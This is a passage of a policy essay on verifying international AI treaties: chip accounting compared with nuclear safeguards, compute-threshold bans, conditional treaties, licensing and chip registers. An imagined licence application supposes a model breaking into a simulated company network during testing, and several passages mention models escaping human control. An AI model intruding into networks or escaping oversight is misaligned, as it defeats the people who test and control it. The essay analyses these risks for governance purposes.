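In some respects chips are easier to account for than plutonium. They are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, so counting them avoids the measurement error that comes with powders and liquids. In the scheme Baker describes, inspectors would pick serial numbers at random from the register and ask the operator to produce those chips. They would also count the chips in the server rooms and watch the exits, in case someone moved unlisted chips during the visit. Chips last only a few years in normal use, whereas plutonium remains usable for a very long time, so a hidden stock of old chips should become less of a threat.

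AI chips also have fewer suppliers to watch than nuclear goods do. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield reports between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each good covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear export controls. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three.

Chips are also harder to track than nuclear material. Work with nuclear material leaves particles that an inspector can collect by wiping a surface with a cloth and send to a laboratory for analysis. The IAEA found particles of processed uranium at three suspected sites in Iran, and Iran struggled to explain them. Chips leave no comparable trace, so once someone has removed them from a room, an inspector may have no physical evidence that they were ever there.

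Chips also have much broader civilian uses than nuclear material. Baker roughly estimated in 2023 that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less, if the rules covered only very large AI projects. Most of today's AI chips did not exist then, so inspections could now cost considerably more.

The largest difference is that someone can misuse a chip without moving it. A country has to take plutonium out of its container to make a bomb, and a seal or camera can reveal that. But an operator could switch a fleet of chips from inference to forbidden training without breaking any seals. In this respect, a chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than like uranium itself. Baker notes that a country can rearrange centrifuges that make reactor fuel to make weapons material instead. That requires changing the equipment, whereas a chip may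 need only different software.

Inspectors would therefore have to account for what the chips compute, and those accounts would again be subject to measurement error. They could check a chip cap by counting, as they count fuel rods, but checking a training threshold is more like measuring plutonium in solution. For the fleet of 100,000 H100s from the previous section, a 1% error in a year's accounts would be 8.76 million chip-hours, enough for about 31 training runs of 10^24 FLOP.

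### Where the comparison with test bans fails

Nuclear test bans became practical largely because each side could monitor the other from a distance. An underground explosion sends out seismic waves that a foreign government can record without permission. A training run has no such signal. Its heavy electricity use doesn't reliably give it away, because a data centre that answers chatbot questions also uses a great deal of power. A ban on training runs would therefore probably require access to the data centres, which would make it much more intrusive than a test ban.

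An engineer can also easily interrupt a training run, saving the model's parameters and resuming months later in another building. Several data centres can each do part of the work. The 1976 rule on groups of explosions shows how a treaty can define such cases, but it worked because instruments could distinguish the individual explosions. An inspector who found one part of a divided training run might not recognise it as part of a larger run.

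Detecting a violation afterwards is also less useful under a training ban than under a test ban. A country that has tested a nuclear device still has to build weapons and the means of delivering them, so other governments gain something by learning of the test. A forbidden training run produces the dangerous model itself, which its owner can copy at almost no cost. By the time inspectors proved the violation, sanctions might be too late. A training ban therefore has to prevent or interrupt runs, which test-ban monitoring networks were not built to do.

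The limits also measure different things. Yield is the force of an explosion, and a 150-kiloton explosion is as powerful today as it was in 1974. FLOP measure the computation used to train a model, and the same amount produces a more capable model as algorithms and data improve. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their 10^24 FLOP limit to be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time an agreement takes effect. The test-ban treaty's limit still meant the same thing when the treaty entered into force after 16 years, but a training threshold would be outdated after such a delay.

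The nuclear figures are not completely fixed either. Baker reports that critics think a bomb could need only an eighth to a half of the IAEA's significant quantities, and the amount depends partly on the builder's skill. But physics sets a minimum for plutonium, while nobody knows the minimum amount of computing needed for a dangerous AI, so a cap that is safe today could become unsafe even if nobody adds a chip. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect, which seems essential.

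### Who uses the nuclear comparison, and who rejects it

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some borrow from nuclear strategy and others from nuclear institutions. The deterrence plan MAIM, for example, adapts the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, while Belfield models an international AI agency on the IAEA and his Secure Chips Agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He says his plans would be much less attractive if larger training runs stopped producing better models, or if better algorithms or distributed training made large data centres unnecessary.

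*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also proposes a counterpart to the IAEA. It would certify the total computing used to train a model, the model's general design and number of parameters, the completion of safety tests, and restrictions on where and how people may use the model. Only the first is much like nuclear accounting. Deciding whether a developer has tested a model well enough is closer to what a medicines regulator does.

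*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that this difference undermines the whole comparison. IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of nuclear material, but AI capabilities offer nothing equivalent to count or measure. Unless the designers of an "IAEA for AI" solve this problem, they will copy the agency's form without the physical evidence it depends on. The objection is strong against treaties that limit what models can do, but weaker against a chip cap, because inspectors can count chips. Training thresholds fall in between, since FLOP are measurable in principle but leave little physical evidence.

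Hatz lists other reasons critics give for rejecting the comparison: AI is a general-purpose technology, private companies lead its development, software is hard to detect, and experts disagree about the danger. She replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two cases differ, because it can show which policies will not work for AI. That seems right, though it supports studying nuclear history more than copying nuclear institutions. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) similarly examines how past agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological technology dealt with violations. One of its lessons is that an AI agreement needs a way to adapt to rapid technical change.

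Baker, who did most of his study as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, is more optimistic than the critics. He concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on large training runs would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have already managed. To prepare, someone would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check what chips are doing without exposing private data, and governments would have to set up an incomplete inspection system early so that they could strengthen it later. The methods for checking chips are still unfinished, which is why Scher and colleagues rely on inspectors at the sites.

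Nuclear history also suggests that good inspection methods are not enough to secure an agreement. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. According to research cited by Hatz, the Soviet Union refused because it believed the plan would preserve America's lead. By the same account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

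The superpowers did not accept the accounting that they required of other states. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France let the IAEA inspect only selected civilian facilities, under voluntary agreements, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Most AI chips are in the United States and China, so an AI treaty would need its most thorough inspections in two of the countries where the IAEA has never had to account for all the nuclear material.

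## Banning training runs above a compute threshold

The earliest proposals for an AI treaty describe what to forbid in much more detail than how to inspect. Most rely on a use limit that bars anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of compute. In these proposals, chips matter mainly because a government that knows where they are has some chance of noticing a forbidden training run.

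### A worldwide moratorium

On 29 March 2023, an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), refused to sign it. In his TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), he called the pause better than nothing but said the letter asked for too little.

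Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite moratorium on large training runs everywhere, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. In passages quoted in a forum post titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he proposed a ceiling on the compute anyone may use to train an AI. Governments would lower it over the years as training algorithms became more efficient. They would also track every GPU sold and shut down all large GPU clusters. He gave no figure for the ceiling or for the size of a large cluster.

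Closing large clusters is a drastic limit on chips. Under a training ban alone, a company that owned a large cluster could break the rule within hours. If the clusters were closed, the company would first have to rebuild one, and GPU sales records might show this.

Enforcement was the most disputed part of the article. Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country outside the agreement, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. One commenter on the forum post replied that this makes sense only if disaster is nearly certain otherwise, as Yudkowsky believes. The commenter put the chance below 20% and called the plan "absolutely insane". Others answered that governments would try diplomacy and sanctions first, and that Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007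 without starting a war. But neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons, so those cases are weak evidence about what would follow a strike on China or the United States.

### A draft treaty with two thresholds

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, November 2023) puts a training ban into legal form. Its "compute cap" limits the size of training runs but not the number of chips a party can own.

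Article II contains the main obligations. Parties must prohibit any AI system, civilian or military, above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. For systems between a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold, parties must require developers and users to show they have suitable safeguards, such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits. The article also bans human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much compute they use.

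The prohibition covers possessing and using a system as well as developing it. GPT-4's training almost certainly exceeded the 10^24 FLOP threshold already, so a literal reading would have required OpenAI to delete the model. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both openly released in 2025, also exceed the threshold. Anyone can keep copies of them on an ordinary disk, and monitoring data centres would do little to find those copies.

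Another difficulty is that Article I defines only 32-bit operations as FLOP, but developers now do most large-scale training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Read literally, the treaty would leave most of the computation in a modern run uncounted. Scher and colleagues' later draft closes this gap by counting 8-bit operations in full.

The lower threshold also extends the treaty to very small operators. One H100 working at half its peak 8-bit speed performs 10^21 FLOP in about 12 days. Under Article V, however, parties must report only "large concentrations" of advanced hardware, and the article doesn't define "large". A government could therefore meet its reporting duty without knowing about many of the developers it had promised to regulate.

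Article III has the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold, and recognises that dangerous AI will need less compute over time. Article X provides for a yearly conference on the whole treaty. Neither includes a voting rule for changing a threshold. Article VI would let a new international agency adjust both thresholds, but it obliges the parties only to negotiate in good faith to create that agency. If those negotiations stalled, the limit might stay at 10^24 because nobody had clear authority to change it.

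The agency could also lift the moratorium, which has no expiry date, if it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

Under Article IV, each party must develop and regularly test an emergency plan. It must show that it can stop a training run before or immediately after it crosses the Moratorium Threshold, or stop a dangerous model from spreading, for example by cutting off online access to it. Each government would use these powers within its own country, and the article gives no outside body the right to intervene. Since 100,000 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, a government would need automatic monitoring to stop a run that close to the threshold.

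The remaining duties are mostly promises to cooperate. Article VII commits the parties to work in good faith towards sharing the benefits of safe AI, but does not specify which benefits or who would pay. Article VIII sets up a hotline between leaders and protects whistleblowers, and Article IX calls for negotiations to end any AI arms race. Article XI lets countries adopt stricter rules based on other measures, such as test performance.

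The treaty would enter into force 60 days after a second country ratified it, so two small states with no AI industry could bring it into effect. A party could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Because the treaty doesn't limit chips, that party could lawfully keep adding to its fleet until it left, then cross the threshold within hours. This is probably the draft's greatest weakness, and a chip cap would address it.

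### The 2023 open letter and the Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation

Another open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, appeared shortly before the first global AI Safety Summit, in November 2023. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, according to ContentEngine's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty*, a syndicated press release. The letter proposed four components:

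- international thresholds on the compute used to train any one model, with a procedure for lowering them as algorithms improve;
- a joint laboratory for AI safety, on the model of the European physics centre CERN;
- shared access to AI models known to be safe, so that countries have less reason to race;
- a commission to monitor compliance.

None of these limits or counts chips, although the commission would presumably need to know where they were.

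The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, a draft from the same year, proposed similar ideas with specific compute thresholds. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, attribute the draft to Tolga Bilge. Only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could develop models above 2.5×10^25 FLOP. The laboratory could therefore use up to 250 times as much compute for a training run as anyone else. These limits also apply to training runs, not chips.

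Miotti and Wasil list Bilge's draft among the models for their own treaty, and in another paper they proposed a similar exception, under which only a Multinational AGI Consortium could develop models above 10^24 FLOP. This is attractive because countries giving up the most advanced AI would keep a share in developing it. But such an exception fits badly with the reason for the ban. If nobody knows how to control such a system, an international laboratory doesn't either. It would have the advantage of being able to move more cautiously than competing companies, but it might still lose control of what it built.

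### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

In November 2024, Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, proposed in TIME a different kind of agreement that would let AI development continue until the danger came close. Barten built on a suggestion by Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and others that developers make "if-then commitments", which take effect when an AI shows a capability agreed in advance to be too dangerous.

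Under his Conditional AI Safety Treaty, countries would halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would decide how close is too close. Scholefield and colleagues turned this into a fuller proposal, which would work as follows:

1. The institutes set a training threshold and revise it when necessary.
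2. Any developer above the threshold submits to audits of its models, its security and its management of risk.
3. The institutes or other public bodies test the model at intervals during development, with some access to its inner workings.
4. If the institutes find that the model poses an unacceptable risk, the government concerned makes sure that development pauses.

Scholefield and colleagues don't propose a number for the threshold, and crossing it starts scrutiny but isn't a violation. Miotti and Wasil's treaty makes a run of 2×10^24 FLOP illegal even if the resulting model would be harmless, while the conditional treaty could allow a run a thousand times larger if the institutes were satisfied. The 2025 version also widens the grounds for a pause from loss of control to misuse and other malfunctions, and it allows no exemption for an international laboratory.

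The main argument for waiting is that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* mentions estimates from two or three years to a decade. If a standing ban began too early, countries would lose years of benefits. A conditional treaty would be easier to sign because it would require little of its members until they needed it, but governments would have to make the real sacrifice later, probably when the model in question was most valuable to them.

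The treaty depends heavily on the institutes' tests, which Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge are immature. Small changes to a prompt can change a model's score considerably, and nobody can anticipate every way a model might do harm. The paper cites a warning from Britain's institute that such tests cannot certify a system as safe.

The proposal by Scholefield and colleagues seems to assign the burden of proof in two conflicting ways. It says the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but it requires a pause when they determine that the model does. With today's tests, an institute might often be unable to establish either. If training must pause when an institute is unsure, the treaty could be almost as strict as a standing ban, but if training can continue, the treaty might stop very little.

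In his TIME article, Barten came closer to the strict reading. Developers could keep building general AI if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, the level he said society accepts for nuclear reactors. Scholefield and colleagues cite a different reactor standard, an American goal of less than 0.01% a year for damage to the core, and leave the figure for AI open. Nuclear engineers can estimate such risks from the failure rates of pumps and valves. AI developers have no comparable way to calculate the chance that a new model will escape control, so they might be unable to show honestly that they meet either figure.

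The institutes might also disagree with each other. Scholefield and colleagues expect that some tests would need security clearances, so an institute might be able to run them only on models developed in its own country. Other governments would then have to trust the results. Barten's article listed China among the countries with a safety institute, but the 2025 paper notes that China had no official national one, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

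This treaty would track chips only to detect violations. Sellers and buyers would report transfers of AI hardware, cloud companies would identify their customers and report how much compute they used, and governments could look for undeclared data centres using customs records, satellite images and electricity use. Inspectors could then visit the sites. The treaty would not stop a country from accumulating chips before a pause began. Breakout times would therefore be very short at the start of a pause, just when the AI being paused was closest to being dangerous.

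### The thresholds against today's largest runs

By late 2025, Epoch AI estimated the largest training runs at about 5×10^26 FLOP. The current record may well be higher. The table compares this figure with the thresholds above and with two domestic thresholds, one in the European Union's AI Act and one in President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which Donald Trump has since revoked. The domestic thresholds trigger duties for developers but don't ban the training run. The last column assumes 8-bit precision and half of peak speed.

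| FLOP | What happens above this level | Largest run of late 2025, as a multiple | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti and Wasil: regulation | 500,000 | 10 seconds |
| 10^23 | Bilge: only the joint laboratory may train | 5,000 | 17 minutes |
| 10^24 | Miotti and Wasil: ban | 500 | 2.8 hours |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act: testing, security and reporting duties | 50 | 28 hours |
| 2.5×10^25 | Bilge: ban for everyone | 20 | 2.9 days |
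| 10^26 | Biden's executive order: reporting duties | 5 | 12 days |

Both treaty bans would therefore outlaw the kind of training that leading companies already do. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP and 81 will exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028, with the number added each year also rising. The paper is about domestic regulation, where more models mean more work for regulators and more paperwork for developers. The same projections give a rough estimate of how many models a treaty ban would rule out.

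Models trained with hundreds of times more than 10^24 FLOP haven't caused a catastrophe, which is some evidence that the ban could safely begin at a higher threshold. But those models were trained with past methods, and runs of the same size will produce more capable models as algorithms improve.

### Is compute a good measure of danger?

All these thresholds are based on the assumption that larger training runs are more dangerous. Sara Hooker disputed this in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). As quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), she wrote that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that fixed thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. Larger runs have produced better models, but this is an empirical pattern and is not guaranteed to continue.

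*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists three ways for a model to become more capable without a large training run of its own:

- A developer can spend more compute at inference, for example by having the model reason at length or produce many answers and keep the best.
- It can use distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one.
- It can fine-tune an existing model, typically with less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training.

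Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, respond directly to Hooker's paper. They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but argue that she neglects the purpose of the thresholds. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, the calculation takes little effort, and an outsider such as a cloud company can check it without learning trade secrets. Cutting compute to avoid the rule usually produces a weaker model. Tests of a finished model's capabilities are a better measure of risk, but they come too late to decide which models need attention before training. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute as an initial filter, then examining the models it selects more closely. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reaches much the same conclusion.

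This is a good defence of the European rule and of the conditional treaty, but it only partly supports a ban. Heim and Koessler say that compute alone generally shouldn't determine which safety measures a developer must take. They accept precautionary measures based on compute if regulators can remove those that prove unnecessary. Miotti and Wasil's moratorium might narrowly qualify, since their agency could lift it. But to do so, the agency would have to show that superintelligence is safe, which is far harder than showing that one model is harmless.

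A ban can work even if compute is only loosely connected to danger, as long as no dangerous model takes less than the permitted amount. Banning a harmless model forfeits its benefits, which may be large, but missing a dangerous one could do far more harm. Anyone who accepts that comparison should want a low threshold, which is also less exposed to Hooker's objection. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues place near the frontier, each took about a hundredth of the compute of the largest runs. A ban starting at 10^26 FLOP would have allowed both, while one starting at 10^24 would have prohibited them.

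Developments since 2024, when Hooker's paper and Heim and Koessler's came out, have mostly strengthened Hooker's case. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually used so little compute. Yet they also cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training could raise a model's performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its reasoning models, which rely much more than earlier models on reinforcement learning and on long computations at inference. A treaty that counted only pre-training would now miss a good deal of what makes a model capable. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement by Scher and colleagues lists a separate ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP.

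Even with better accounting, a company could train a model lawfully and then make it more capable by using more compute for inference, without any further training for a treaty to count. Miotti and Wasil's outright ban on human-level AI would cover such a system in principle, but someone would have to test its capabilities, so the treaty would depend on the same immature tests as the conditional one. A chip cap would limit this directly, because a party with fewer chips can also do less inference.

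## Licensing large training runs, with chip registration as a backstop

A licence is permission that an authority can refuse, make conditional or withdraw. Under a licensing system, a developer planning a training run above the threshold has to apply and can't start until the authority agrees. A ban forbids such runs for everyone. A reporting duty only requires the developer to tell the authority about the run, and the developer can go ahead even if the authority objects.

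*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, proposes a typical reporting duty. Frontier developers would file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated AI research, and would report any important change within four business days. These reports could alert officials to a danger, but wouldn't by themselves let officials stop the work. Governments have mostly proposed milder measures like this. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, an issue of a UN Foundation newsletter, lists their proposals at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. The list includes mandatory testing, incident reporting and a framework convention, but no licensing of training runs.

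In practice, a licence can amount to anything from a reporting duty with a waiting period, if the authority approves every application, to a ban, if it sets a condition that nobody can meet. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". Nobody can supply such evidence today for a system close to superintelligence, so an authority that applied the test honestly would have to refuse the licence.

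Under licensing, a developer has to wait for a licence if the testers are unsure. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty does not specify what happens in that case.

### OpenAI's inspecting authority

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggests that the world will eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers meet safety standards, limit how widely they deploy a model, and regulate how they secure it. Tracking compute and energy use would help it find these projects. The proposal doesn't specify the threshold.

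They mention licences only for models below the threshold, which they want to keep free of "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". That implies licences above it, but the powers they list don't clearly include refusing a training run. The authority could let a company train a model and then restrict its release, which would be too late if the danger came from the model escaping or being stolen. They also suggest that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year, with the new authority backing the agreement. This comes closer to a real licence for training, because the authority would have to refuse runs it expected to exceed the limit.

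Under OpenAI's proposal, companies would first adopt parts of the system voluntarily, individual countries would then make those parts mandatory, and the international agency would come later. The agency would deal only with existential risk and would let each country decide other matters, such as what an AI may say.

Altman and his co-authors also argued against trying to stop superintelligence, because that would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and might still fail. This is a fair objection to a ban, but it also applies to licensing. An authority that refuses a licence needs to know whether the company trains anyway, which requires much of the same surveillance. Unlike a ban, licensing gives most applicants a reason to cooperate with inspectors, because they can expect to get a licence, but a company loses that reason if its application is rejected.

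### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (August 2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than license companies. Members would agree on standards for overseeing AI, and the organisation would check whether each country's laws and regulator met them. National regulators would oversee the companies. Scholefield and colleagues report that Trager and colleagues suggest a threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

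Members would penalise an uncertified country by refusing imports of goods whose supply chains involve its AI. They could also refuse to sell that country specialised chips, and the organisation could make both restrictions a condition of certification. A government that wanted to sell to members would then have to regulate its own developers and restrict trade with countries that didn't.

One of the models for this plan is the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency that audits how governments oversee aviation and leaves them to regulate the airlines. Regroup Playbook also recommends aviation as a model for AI. It argues that governments restricted access to nuclear technology from the start, whereas AI, like flying, is already part of daily life. It adds that aviation rules have adapted as propeller planes gave way to jets that can land themselves.

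The import ban would be harder to enforce than a ban on a foreign airline. A country can refuse to let the airline's planes land, but a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an AI from an uncertified country to design a car or a medicine. The ban would be easier to apply to AI services sold directly, or to all goods of certain kinds from the uncertified country, though the second would be very costly for both sides. Trade sanctions also have little effect on a government that wants an advanced model for its armed forces and doesn't plan to export anything made with it. The plan by Trager and colleagues covers only civilian AI, so it wouldn't restrict that government's military projects anyway.

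Importing countries could use the same sanction without waiting for the United States or China. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an article by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who suggest that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and EU members make access to their combined markets conditional on safety rules, including independent audits and mandatory testing before deployment. This could work on companies that need foreign customers. But the testing would come after training, so it would discourage an unlicensed run only if the company expected to fail or if buyers also insisted on seeing a training licence.

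### Licences for developers and for runs

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* proposes a more detailed system, which would license developers and also require them to get approval before each large training run. The developer licence would let a regulator assess whether an organisation is fit to do such work at all, for instance whether it can protect a model from theft. It would also let the regulator punish a serious violation by closing a company's whole training programme, a much stronger threat than cancelling one run.

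The plan supports these licences with a registry of chip locations, reports on how much compute people use, and customer checks by companies that rent out compute. It also limits the computing speed of data centres, which would slow an unlicensed run. Of the eight works that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only *A Narrow Path* combines developer licences, approval before training and customer checks.

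The same comparison shows two gaps in the plan. Koopmanschap and Barten list two methods for auditing a declared run afterwards, which are repeating part of the computation and having the developer produce a cryptographic proof of it. The plan includes inspectors at the sites but neither of these methods, so an inspector who suspected that a company had understated its compute would have to rely on usage reports and observation. The plan also doesn't track chips as they leave the factory, although six of the eight works include this. Its registry would depend on buyers declaring their chips, with no manufacturers' list to check those declarations against.

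ControlAI proposes licensing for powerful AI below the level it would prohibit, not as a way to build superintelligence safely. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, called for an international prohibition on superintelligence in an article for the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026, and wrote that reviews before deployment fall far short of what the danger requires.

### One laboratory with the sole right to train

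Miotti and Wasil would exempt the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) from a training ban. Miotti had earlier proposed MAGIC with Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis, in October 2023, and their design had no licensees. Member countries would share the benefits and enforce a moratorium on everyone outside the consortium, though companies could continue to build narrow AI. The three set aside the question of whether governments would agree.

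A monopoly would make some of the work easier. A licensing authority has to judge many applications and monitor many sites, and the companies it licenses still compete with one another. If only MAGIC may train above the threshold, inspectors can treat any other large run as illegal without checking its paperwork. But a licensing authority can refuse a developer without giving up anything of its own, while MAGIC's managers would have to stop their own project, and no rival laboratory could check their judgement.

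Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare three approaches: an international monopoly, a system based on verification, and non-proliferation, in which the countries that have a technology try to keep it from spreading. They conclude that it is too soon to say which is most feasible for AI. A treaty could also combine a monopoly with licences. Scholefield and colleagues describe a plan by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others in which national regulators could license models up to a "tolerable" level of risk, and a joint international laboratory would develop riskier ones. Nobody could develop models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety measures existed.

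Two more recent essays are about whether the leading powers have reason to hold back. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. The companion essay, Just Security's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), followed a day later. Even if Martin and Kelly are right, each government would still want proof that the other was restraining itself. A national licensing office can't provide that proof unless foreign officials can see which applications it refuses and whether the companies obey.

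### An imagined application

Suppose a treaty sets the licence threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and a company wants to train a model on 40,000 H100s for 60 days. At 8-bit precision and half of peak speed, the run would take about 2×10^26 FLOP, twenty times the threshold. The company declares this figure to its national regulator, along with where the chips are, how it will protect the model's parameters and when it will pause training to test the model.

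The regulator checks the chip register and finds that the company has 60,000 H100s. The company says the other 20,000 serve its customers. In 60 days those chips could add 10^26 FLOP to the run, so the regulator asks for regular reports on how the company is using them.

It then approves the run with conditions. The company may not exceed the declared total. It must pause after every 5×10^25 FLOP, or about every 15 days, so that outside testers can examine the model. The company must run the tests on computers with no route to the internet, and it needs separate permission to release the model.

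Inspectors compare the company's records with the site's electricity use and the number of chips operating there. The treaty might also require firmware licensing, which a few of the proposals include. The chips would then stop working unless the regulator periodically renewed their authorisation, and inspectors would have less to do.

At the third pause, on about day 44, the model breaks into a simulated company network, which the licence listed as a reason to stop. The regulator withdraws permission, but the company still has a model that is three-quarters trained. If it copied the parameters to a rented cluster of 100,000 H100s, it could finish the run in less than six days. The withdrawal must therefore cover the saved model as well as the chips, and the regulator must be confident that no other copy exists, which is very hard to verify.

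The United States has already done something like the last step without a licensing law. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, according to Miotti's article in Persuasion, and Anthropic then disabled the models for everyone. The worldwide shutdown lasted 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks.

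The episode shows that a government can quickly take a finished model out of use when the developer obeys. It is weaker evidence that a government could stop a training run, and no evidence of what would happen if a developer resisted. The way officials acted also drew criticism. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite two legal scholars, Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such control less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. A licensing statute could at least set out the grounds for withdrawal and let the company appeal.

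### What a chip register adds

A developer that expects a refusal, or wants to avoid the delay, might not apply for a licence. The regulator would then have no file on the developer, no licence conditions to enforce and no inspection scheduled. A chip register lists everyone who has enough chips to do the training. The regulator can remove the licence holders from that list to see who could train without permission, then ask them how they are using their chips.

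The register has to include fairly small owners to be useful as a backstop. On the same assumptions as before, about 320 H100s can perform 10^25 FLOP in a year. The number falls to 32 for a threshold of 10^24 and rises to 3,200 for 10^26. Most owners of clusters that size have no plans to train a frontier model, so the regulator would need usage reports or some other way to decide whom to visit.

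Customer checks cover developers that own no chips. If cloud companies have to identify their customers and report the large ones, the regulator can see who is approaching the threshold. A customer could still rent from four providers and stay below the reporting level at each, so someone has to combine the reports, across borders if necessary.

Much of this information is missing today. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole, and 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Inspectors would also need to know where the chips are, and the large sites that Epoch AI has identified hold only 15% of the total, though it was not trying to find the small ones.

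Just 1% of the 3.36 million chips, gathered at one unlisted site, could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about three and a half days. A compulsory register would reduce this uncertainty if inspectors could trust the entries, and manufacturers' sales records would help show who had failed to register.

Koopmanschap and Barten would go further than a backstop. They argue that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under some form of control, whether or not its owner has applied for a license. This is safer than a register that officials consult only when they become suspicious, but it would cost much more, because a threshold of 10^25 would require monitoring every cluster of 320 chips. Their rule seems practical if the threshold is high, but if it is low, a government might only be able to afford the register and some random visits.

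### Judging a model before it exists

Regulators have to decide on an application before there is a model to test, so critics can reasonably say that they will be guessing. The campaign group PauseAI wants thresholds to cover models that are expected to exceed GPT-4's abilities, but admits that such abilities are hard to predict. Test results are hard to interpret even when the model is finished. Scholefield and colleagues cite an argument by the researcher Righetti that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, it might answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon.

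Most of the institutions needed for this work are also missing. In June 2026 OpenAI published a plan for American regulation, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, points out that the plan is much more specific about federal law overriding state law than about measurement methods, threshold definitions or the bodies that would assess models. According to Regroup Playbook, companies want to audit AI models against a globally recognised benchmark, but none exists.

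The best reply is that an official can start by judging the company rather than the model, checking in advance whether it has good security, a credible plan for testing and a way to stop. Permission can then come in stages, as in the imagined application, so nobody has to predict on the first day what the model will do on the sixtieth. Regulators approve new medicines in a similar way, letting a company give a drug to a few volunteers before it starts a large trial. Righetti suggests working out what evidence would persuade a sceptical government and then designing tests to produce it, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts with access to a model could make a biological weapon.

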